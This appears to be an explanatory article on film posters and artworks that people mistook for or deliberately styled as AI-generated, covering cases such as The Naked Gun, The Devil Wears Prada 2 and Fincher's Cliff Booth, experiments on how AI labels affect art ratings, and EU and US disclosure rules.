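Creative Bloq's *The Fantastic Four controversy shows AI has ruined poster design* suggested how the Fantastic Four poster's oddities could have arisen without AI. The repeated faces looked more like old-fashioned compositing, in which a designer assembles a picture from separate pieces. A man in the picture might originally have been pointing, until somebody told an artist to add a flag.

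Faces in an AI-generated crowd may resemble one another but will rarely match exactly, because they come from random noise, whereas a designer who copies and pastes a face gets an exact match. If the faces in Marvel's crowd are identical, they support the denial, even though viewers treated them as evidence against it.

There was no such denial in the dispute over *IT: Welcome to Derry*, HBO's prequel series to the Stephen King adaptation *It*. HBO released the first of its retro posters on 30 September 2025, according to Q106.5, a radio station in Maine. The series is set in 1962, and theGeek's *It: Welcome to Derry Posters Spark AI Controversy* explains that the posters imitate old advertisements for cereal, toys and cinemas.

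Creative Bloq's *New IT poster AI conspiracy proves the internet has trust issues* describes how viewers closely examined the hands and furniture in the poster. Some thought AI had produced the faults, and others replied that human art is naturally imperfect. One Reddit user, who was undecided before settling on AI, listed inconsistent divisions between the cinema seats, popcorn that defies gravity, a drink lid twisted like a Möbius strip and a figure without fingernails. All of these could be AI errors, but the user also listed a character whose socks match his trousers, which is not a mistake.

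The retro style makes the question harder. Mid-century advertising often showed smooth, stiff, cheerful families, and an illustrator who copied it faithfully would produce some of the qualities people now associate with AI. Huang and colleagues suggested a similar reason why so many of their participants mistook *American Gothic* for the AI image.

The lack of a credit also made people suspicious. Dread Central's *‘IT: Welcome to Derry’ Posters Prompt Backlash Over Suspected Use of AI* reports that the official accounts posted the pictures without naming an artist. An advertising agency, Cold Open, then did the same. This is weak evidence, because studios seldom credit a poster's illustrator. HBO had not answered the accusations when theGeek wrote about them, and no answer from HBO, Cold Open or an artist seems to have appeared in the year since. If an illustrator painted the posters, HBO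 could easily have ended the argument by naming that person. But companies ignore most complaints on social media, so HBO's silence is weak evidence too.

Without Neon's credit and making-of video, the poster for *Artificial* could have ended up in the same position. Its faults are more obvious than a missing fingernail, and only the printed line and the film's subject would have suggested to viewers that they were a joke.

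### Human work that imitates AI: "The Naked Gun"

The poster for *The Naked Gun* shows Liam Neeson as the policeman Frank Drebin Jr. with his pistol. JoBlo's *Hilarious new Naked Gun poster spoofs AI use* (2025) counts eight fingers on the gun and quotes a tagline stating that no AI was used to make the poster. Collinson (2025) reported on the poster in *No AI was used in the new poster for The Naked Gun* on 29 June 2025, about a month before the film opened.

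The joke in the *Naked Gun* poster is quick to understand because an extra finger is the most famous AI error, and the tagline sounds like a deadpan lie from Drebin. If the tagline is true, the joke still works because someone bothered to add the fingers by hand. BGR's *Liam Neeson’s The Naked Gun just roasted AI* (2025) took the poster as mockery of AI, and there is little sign that anyone mistook the fingers for a blunder.

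Nobody seems to have reported who designed the poster or how they made the hand. BGR credits the picture to Paramount Pictures, but that kind of credit only identifies who supplied the image. Ordinary photo editing would have been enough to make the hand. Another poster in the campaign showed Neeson and his co-star Pamela Anderson in a tangle of arms, so the designers were already playing with limbs.

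The tagline is therefore the main evidence that people made the poster without AI, and it is part of a joke. Its claim is probably true, because a studio that mocked AI while using it would risk a humiliating leak. But nobody has supported the claim with a name or a working file, so there is less evidence for it than for Neon's statement.

### Human work that passed for AI: "The Devil Wears Prada 2"

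In *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, the magazine editor Miranda Priestly, played by Meryl Streep, faces an online backlash after failing to vet an article. Somebody circulates a picture of her working in a fast-food restaurant, captioned "Would you like some lies with that?" In the story, the picture is meant to be an AI-generated meme.

The digital artist Alexis Franklin painted the picture. When *The Devil Wears Prada 2* opened, Franklin wrote on Instagram that the director, David Frankel, had asked for it. TheWrap's *‘The Devil Wears Prada 2’ AI-Generated Art Was Actually Created by Humans* quotes several replies from followers. One had assumed the picture was AI because this suited the film's message. Another had thought it was an AI advertisement and had been indignant that anyone would use Streep's face that way.

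These commenters wrongly judged the picture to be AI, but their mistake was very reasonable. The film presented the picture as AI, so they had no particular reason to doubt it, and at least one of them relied more on the story than on any visible fault. A few comments under an artist's own post cannot show how many cinemagoers made the same mistake.

It is less clear how far Franklin changed her style to imitate AI. The A.V. Club's *The Devil Wears Prada 2 hired a real human artist* says the production hired her specifically to reproduce the look of AI. But Franklin called the picture something she "would've painted in my free time", and TheWrap does not mention any deliberate mistakes. She may not have needed to change her style, because a polished digital portrait of a celebrity serving burgers already looks enough like an AI meme.

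Franklin also posted a time-lapse of the work, which Geo News' *How ‘The Devil Wears Prada 2' created film's AI-generated meme?* treats as proof. As with Neon's video, the recording is fairly convincing because a named artist has publicly claimed the work, but it covers only this picture. TheWrap says humans made the whole series of supposedly AI-generated pictures in the film, but does not name anyone else who worked on them.

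Creative Bloq's *How a Devil Wears Prada 2 artist nailed AI slop* describes fans as delighted. Franklin's picture had to pass for AI while the film was running, and would have failed in a small way if the audience had suspected a human artist, whereas Thompson's poster works best when people realise that somebody is imitating AI.

### The same week's complaints about "Cliff Booth"

On 19 November 2026, the day Neon released its poster, people who had seen early screenings of *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* began to complain about AI in the film itself. David Fincher directed it for Netflix from a script by Quentin Tarantino, and Brad Pitt plays the stuntman from *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*. Neon must have finished its poster before these complaints, so the poster was not a response to them.

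The use of AI in David Fincher's new film was at first only alleged. Patrick Tomasso, a film-maker and critic, called it some of the most "blatant and egregious" AI use he had seen in a studio production. *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) lists the signs Tomasso cited: faces that change during a scene, odd physics, garbled fine lines, and swaps of an actor's whole body. He also suspected that the street signs, fire and traffic were AI-generated. Viewers of the trailer noticed two people on a wagon who seem to be holding the horses' reins while facing away from the horses.

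There was also some circumstantial evidence. The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* mentions that the credits include a "generative consultant" and cites a March Bloomberg report that InterPositive, the AI company Netflix bought from Ben Affleck, had helped produce an unnamed Brad Pitt film. Fincher had just told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was not a Luddite, and asked of the technology, "Should we not use it?" But he was speaking generally, and Yee (2026), in *David Fincher Says He’s No ‘Luddite’ When It Comes to AI*, still called the film's use of generative AI "alleged".

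On 25 November a podcast released the next interview, in which Fincher discussed combining an actor's best delivery of a line from one take with the best physical performance from another, and using AI to make the lips match. The Express Tribune's *David Fincher addresses AI backlash over Brad Pitt’s new Cliff Booth film* (2026) presents this as a reply to the criticism. According to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans*, however, he recorded it before critics had seen the film, and neither he nor Netflix had yet responded to the complaints. The A.V. Club's account is more specific and seems more likely. Welch (2026), in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*, quotes a prediction from the interview that actors would in future need to repeat an action only 15 times.

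By 1 December, Fincher had also acknowledged using AI on re-recorded dialogue, to fix wigs and eye lines, and to insert actors into scenes, according to Lopez (2026) in *David Fincher and the Cliff Booth AI Snafu*.

The critics were therefore right that the film contains AI work, but this doesn't confirm every item on their lists. Inserting actors is close to the body swaps that Tomasso described, and altering lips might explain some of the changing faces. Lopez's summary includes nothing about signs, fire, traffic or the wagon. A visual-effects artist could have made some of those mistakes without AI, and the wagon might be a gag, since the film is about a stuntman.

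The wagon matters for judging Thompson's aeroplane because both details show a vehicle the wrong way round, which is not a common type of AI error. If Netflix confirmed that AI had produced the wagon, the aeroplane would look somewhat more like a real AI error.

*David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Fincher as saying, "I'm fixing things you may never be aware of." Landymore objects that viewers noticed many of the changes at once. Both can be right, because viewers may have caught the worst shots and missed the rest. Likewise, film artwork whose AI origin nobody suspects never becomes a news story, so the well-known cases make viewers look better at spotting AI than they probably are.

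### What is new about the "Artificial" poster

*The Naked Gun* and *The Devil Wears Prada 2* are the closest precedents, because people apparently made both pictures to resemble AI work.

| | *The Naked Gun* | *The Devil Wears Prada 2* | *Artificial* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| Planted faults | Extra fingers | None that TheWrap mentions | Up to eight reported |
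| Printed statement | Tagline stating that nobody used AI | None reported | Tiny line crediting humans |
| Named artist | None reported | Alexis Franklin, for one picture | Mike Thompson, with Gravillis |
| Video of the work | None reported | Time-lapse | Making-of video |
| Connection with the film | A general joke about AI | Part of the plot | The film is about an AI company |

Most elements of the poster's approach had been used before. Paramount had combined an imitation AI error with a printed statement almost 17 months earlier, and Franklin had shown her work on video about six months earlier. Neon's statement is weaker than Paramount's because it does not rule out AI tools. Fincher could probably make the same claim about *Cliff Booth*, which has real actors and a large crew.

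The clearest difference is the number of faults. Even if some of the eight reported details are just Thompson's ordinary style, there are enough for viewers to search for and argue about, whereas with Neeson's fingers there is nothing to search for.

Neon's statement also works differently because it is so small. Paramount made its denial part of the joke, so anyone who saw the extra fingers could read the tagline at the same time. Neon put its statement in tiny type at the edge, where a viewer might find it only after noticing the errors. Until then, the viewer could mistake the poster for the kind of careless AI advertising that people had accused A24 and HBO of using.

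The most important difference is probably how closely each artwork fits its film's subject. The extra fingers could have advertised almost any comedy in 2025. Franklin's picture fits its scene closely, but AI is only one of the targets of *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, which is about a fashion magazine. Thompson's imitation is a joke about the kind of product OpenAI makes, and it would make sense even to someone who never found the snakes.

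## Does it matter to viewers whether a person made the picture?

Most people care whether a person made a picture, but the effect in experiments is modest. An "AI-generated" label typically lowers a picture's average rating by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and people often like AI images that have no label. Who made the picture probably matters more for the *Artificial* poster than for most, because its upside-down aeroplane would be a mistake rather than a joke if an image generator had produced it.

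### Reactions to the poster

The published praise comes mainly from journalists who already knew about Thompson. In *Genios*, Padilla calls the poster "una genialidad" (a work of genius), and Bos, Reason Why and Fear also seem to have enjoyed the joke. All four were responding to a person's imitation of AI errors, and would have had little to admire if an image generator had made its usual mistakes.

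It is harder to find out what people thought in the day or so before the press explained the joke. Il Post, Reason Why and Padilla quote no viewers. The closest comparison is probably the follower of Alexis Franklin who was indignant at her picture for *The Devil Wears Prada 2* while it seemed to be AI-generated.

A selection of comments like this does not measure opinion, because indifferent people seldom write anything and journalists choose the remarks that suit the story. Il Post reported that the poster attracted far more notice than usual, but a scandal over real AI errors would also have drawn attention.

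### The Monet that people took for AI

In May 2026 an anonymous conceptual artist called @SHL0MS played the opposite trick on the social network X, posting part of a real *Water Lilies* by Claude Monet and claiming to have just generated it with AI. Monet painted it around 1915, and it is now in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich. The post had X's "Made with AI" label, and the artist asked people to explain in detail why the picture was inferior to a real Monet.

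Many people obliged, complaining about the composition, the depth and the greens, according to *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One called the picture "cluttered slop", and another wrote more than 700 words about its flaws. Several deleted their comments after learning that the picture was not AI-generated, but other users had kept screenshots.

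At least two people disagreed. The oil painter Kendric Tonn pointed out a clear plane of lily pads with a willow reflected in the water, and judged the picture "a very credible Monet", though not one of the best. The art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised a detail from a late Monet by its brushwork.

The 6.7 million figure appears only in the headline, and Lichtenberg does not explain it. It is probably X's count of views, which would include people who scrolled past, suspected a trick or arrived after the reveal, so it does not show how many were fooled.

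The case is also weak evidence that the label changed what people saw. The post asked for faults, so anyone who saw none had little reason to reply, and there was no comparison group that was told the picture was a Monet. Some of the complaints may have been sincere. Monet had cataracts by then, and many people disliked the blurred forms and murky colours of his late paintings long before AI. But the replies show that people readily find reasons for a verdict someone has already given them.

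To support the story, Lichtenberg cites a 2024 study by Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto and says its participants rated works lower after being told that AI had made them. According to Chen and colleagues, however, the 201 participants rated 40 images and estimated for themselves how likely each was to be AI-made, giving lower ratings to those they believed were. The study therefore concerns people's own suspicions, and experiments that assign labels are better evidence of how labels affect ratings.

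### What labels do in experiments

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments in *Where does the bias begin?*. They first generated 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and showed them beside human paintings to more than 240 people, who were paid according to how well they spotted the AI one. They kept 94 that people could not reliably identify as AI. The main experiments used only these pictures, so every "human" label was false.

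In the first experiment, 65 people saw 20 pairs of paintings, with one of each pair labelled as human and the other as AI. Other participants saw the same paintings with the labels swapped. The average rating was 5.29 out of 7 under the human label and 4.87 under the AI label. The researchers also expressed the gap as an effect size, d:

d = (average under AI label − average under human label) ÷ s

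Here s is the variation that remains after accounting for how generous each rater is and how good each painting is. With s at about 1.01, d is −0.42, a small-to-medium effect. If the remaining variation follows a bell curve, a viewer choosing between two equally good pictures would prefer the one labelled as human-made about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

This gap may be larger than it would be outside a laboratory, because showing the two labels side by side encourages viewers to compare them. A person looking at a film poster usually sees one picture, often with no label.

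The second experiment, with 126 students, tested whether the label affects first impressions or later reflection. Some students saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, then rated it quickly. Others looked at each painting for at least five seconds and were told to think about its meaning. Both groups had to click on the label before seeing each painting.

| | Human label | AI label | Gap | Approximate d |
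|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick impression | 5.39 | 5.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Reflection | 5.24 | 4.79 | 0.45 | −0.41 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly when people try to make sense of a picture and assume that an AI had nothing to express. This seems plausible, but the instructions may have produced some of the result. The researchers told the reflective group to consider the "intended creative meaning", which directs attention to what people think an AI lacks. The groups also differed in viewing time, mental load and instructions, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most.

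In the third experiment, some of the 127 participants also read a description of about 30 words for each picture, which suggested what it might evoke but didn't mention its maker. The gap between the labels was significantly smaller for these participants. So people may judge an AI image less harshly when somebody gives them a way to interpret it.

These results suggest that origin should matter a good deal for Thompson's poster, since people stare at it and ask what its details mean. But nobody seems to have tested this. The paintings in the experiments had no obvious errors, whereas viewers who are told that a person made the poster also learn that its errors are probably deliberate. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing the poster to three groups, one told that a person painted it, one told that AI made it and one told nothing. The third group is important because Wang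 and colleagues labelled every picture, so the gap they found could reflect a bias in favour of human work, a bias against AI work or both.

Other research also mostly shows that AI labels lower ratings. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which the labels reduced how beautiful, profound and valuable people found the same paintings, even when participants said that human and AI works were indistinguishable. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychological research, reports the same tendency for music and choreography.

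There is at least one exception. In a 2019 experiment with 288 people, Joo-Wha Hong and Nathaniel Curran found that knowing AI had made a work did not generally change how people judged its artistic value, although those who believed that AI cannot make art did rate it lower. The experiment came before most of the studies above, so it was not a failed replication, and the generators of the time were much weaker. Wang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which the effect depended on whether the art was abstract or figurative, but they found no such difference in their first two experiments. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so the published studies may make the effect look more consistent than it is.

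### AI art without a label

People often like AI images at least as much as human ones when they don't know which is which. In a study by van Hees and colleagues, participants preferred DALL·E 2's imitations to similar works by real painters. But the pictures were small, so the study does not show that people generally prefer AI art.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence (2025)* found no statistically significant difference between the ratings of two AI paintings, which averaged 3.3 out of 5, and two human ones, which averaged 3.2. The AI painting scored clearly higher in one pair and the human painting in the other. With only four paintings, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

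The Astral Codex Ten test, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, is more informative because it was much larger. Six of the ten most popular favourites were AI-generated, including the top one, *Riverside Cafe*. About 56% of all favourites were AI-generated, slightly more than the 52% expected from the other pictures the same people judged.

Dislike of AI art in general did not prevent this. The table compares the people with the lowest and highest opinions of it.

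| | Lowest opinion of AI art | Highest opinion of AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-generated favourite | 47% | 60% |
| Of those, believed a person had made it | 80% | 56% |
| Chose an AI-generated favourite and believed a person had made it | 37% | 34% |

Someone can object to AI art because it affects artists' jobs or uses their work without permission, and still find a particular AI image beautiful, so it would be unfair to call the critics hypocrites. The critics also chose fewer AI images than the enthusiasts did. But the figures are evidence against the idea that people who dislike AI art are reacting only to what they can see.

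Chen and colleagues found that the tendency to think a human made one's favourite picture was strongest among people who most disliked AI art. They were 24.8 percentage points more likely to answer "human" for their favourite than for other pictures, compared with 16.6 points for people who most liked AI art, after adjusting for how readily each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. This difference would be expected if believing in a human maker adds to the enjoyment of people who value human work. But the link is still substantial among people who most liked AI art, which fits the other explanation, that people take their enjoyment as a sign of a human maker.

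The picture test could not show whether people liked a picture before deciding that a person had made it, because they named their favourite after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. People were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human" for each extra point out of seven they gave a poem for quality, although the poems by ChatGPT 3.5 got higher ratings than those by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson. So liking something can apparently make people think that a person made it, although they could already have suspected who wrote a poem and let that influence their rating.

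### Could an image generator have made the same joke?

Even if Padilla is right that an AI could never have the intention behind such a poster, a person using an image generator could.

The Romanian director Radu Jude did something similar in *Dracula* (2025), a film about a director who relies on a fictional chatbot to write a vampire film. It deliberately includes a lot of AI-generated slop to satirise AI. A reviewer for UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, called the idea clever but disliked the film's lack of restraint, complaining that about every third shot seemed to be slop. The reviewer still understood the satire, so a person can evidently express meaning through ugly AI-generated images.

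A painter controls far more of a picture than someone who prompts an AI, but the difference is one of degree. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason. Thompson could presumably explain the shape of each snake, whereas somebody who had typed "branches that are snakes" could explain only why there were snakes. But that person could reject a hundred versions and explain why the last one was right, and a photographer does not choose every leaf in a landscape either. The US Copyright Office similarly concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not normally give a user enough control to be the author, but that creative selection or editing can qualify for copyright protection.

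*GenOlympiad* found that current generators often fail at requests that defy common sense. Someone who wanted an upside-down airliner might have to try many times or turn it over by hand, so an illustrator may still be a more reliable source of imitation AI errors.

Padilla's word "never" is harder to defend. A chatbot could suggest a long nose for a film about a liar, give its reason, and write a new prompt if the nose came out too short. That is an intention if an intention is just a plan that guides action. If an intention also requires feelings or having something at stake, most people would say the chatbot has no intentions. Padilla does not say which meaning applies, and the poster offers no basis for choosing between them.

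A narrower version of Padilla's argument seems right. The philosopher Denis Dutton argued in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that a work of art is partly a performance, so discovering a forgery changes what we think somebody achieved, even if the object looks the same. An AI-generated poster identical to Thompson's would therefore be a different achievement. Using an AI company's own kind of product to mock the company might still be funny, but that would be Jude's kind of joke. Neon's joke needs a person, because the joke is that someone took the trouble to make by hand the mistakes a generator makes by accident.

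### Why companies advertise human work

The site Reason Why compares the poster's message about human talent to the message of this year's Christmas advertisements, many of which used live filming, puppets, plasticine or stop motion, in which animators move objects slightly between photographs. It also reported on 18 November, the day before the poster came out, that the Cambridge Dictionary had chosen "human" as its word of the year.

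Other companies were more openly hostile to AI. *The Economist shades AI in sharp new billboard ads (Fear, 2026)* and *Polaroid's provocative anti-AI ad is making me existential (Fear, 2026)* each cover a campaign from July. Creative Bloq's *Parker only went and made those viral anti-AI pen billboards real* describes how the pen company turned an internet joke into real ads. These three companies sell journalism, instant photography and pens, so they have an obvious interest in praising what people do without AI.

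The more general reason is probably that a polished picture no longer shows that a company spent money and effort, because anyone can now generate one for almost nothing. A company that still pays an illustrator has to tell people, since they may not be able to see the difference, and a making-of video does this well. Lichtenberg mentions a 2004 study by Justin Kruger and colleagues, which found that people value art more when they believe it took more effort.

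Using human-made art also helps a distributor avoid the complaints that A24 and Marvel received, and it pleases actors, writers and illustrators who worry about their jobs. Neon also wants Oscars for *Artificial*. In April 2025 the Academy said that AI tools would neither help nor harm a film's chances, but that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. The rule doesn't cover posters, but one that celebrates human work might still help the film's chances.

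Some filmmakers state in the credits that they didn't use generative AI. A24 released one such film, *Heretic*, about seven months after people complained about the company's AI pictures for *Civil War*. The directors, Scott Beck and Bryan Woods, wanted the statement there, so it may not reflect A24's general policy. Since 2025, Universal has added a warning to some of its films that forbids using them to train AI. This protects the studio's property but doesn't rule out the use of AI in making the film.

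Such messages are better evidence of what companies think audiences want than of how companies work. The week Neon advertised "Art Made by Humans", Netflix had a major film that credited a "generative consultant".

### Disclosure rules in the EU and the US

No rule in force in the EU or the US appears to require a label on a poster that a person painted, however much it looks AI-generated. The rules would require surprisingly little even if an image generator had made this poster.

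| Rule | In force since | Who must act | If AI had made this poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, with extra time for older systems | The generator's provider | A machine-readable mark in the file |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake | Probably nothing |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers of large generators | Hidden information in the file, and the option of a visible label |
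| New York's law on synthetic performers | 9 June 2026 | Advertisers | Probably nothing |

The EU's rule for users depends on its definition of a deepfake as an AI-generated or manipulated picture, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Garfield and the Golden Gate Bridge are real, but few people would think a picture with snakes for branches showed a real scene. A more realistic AI-generated poster, showing Garfield on an ordinary San Francisco street, could well count as a deepfake.

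Even then, the EU has a lighter rule for work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The maker must disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A small line of text at the edge might be enough. It is less clear whether an advertisement for a satirical film itself counts as satire.

The United States has no general federal law that requires labels on AI images. California's law applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, so it would not apply to Neon. New York's law applies to advertisers who knowingly use a synthetic performer, which means an artificial figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable one. Garfield is easy to identify, so his likeness would not count. The law also exempts film advertisements that use a synthetic performer in the same way as the film does.

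Ordinary consumer law may be more relevant to Neon than any of these. US federal law and EU law both forbid misleading advertising, which could include a false claim that a person made something. A regulator would normally also have to show that the claim was likely to affect people's decisions, and it would be hard to argue that many people buy a cinema ticket because of who painted the poster.
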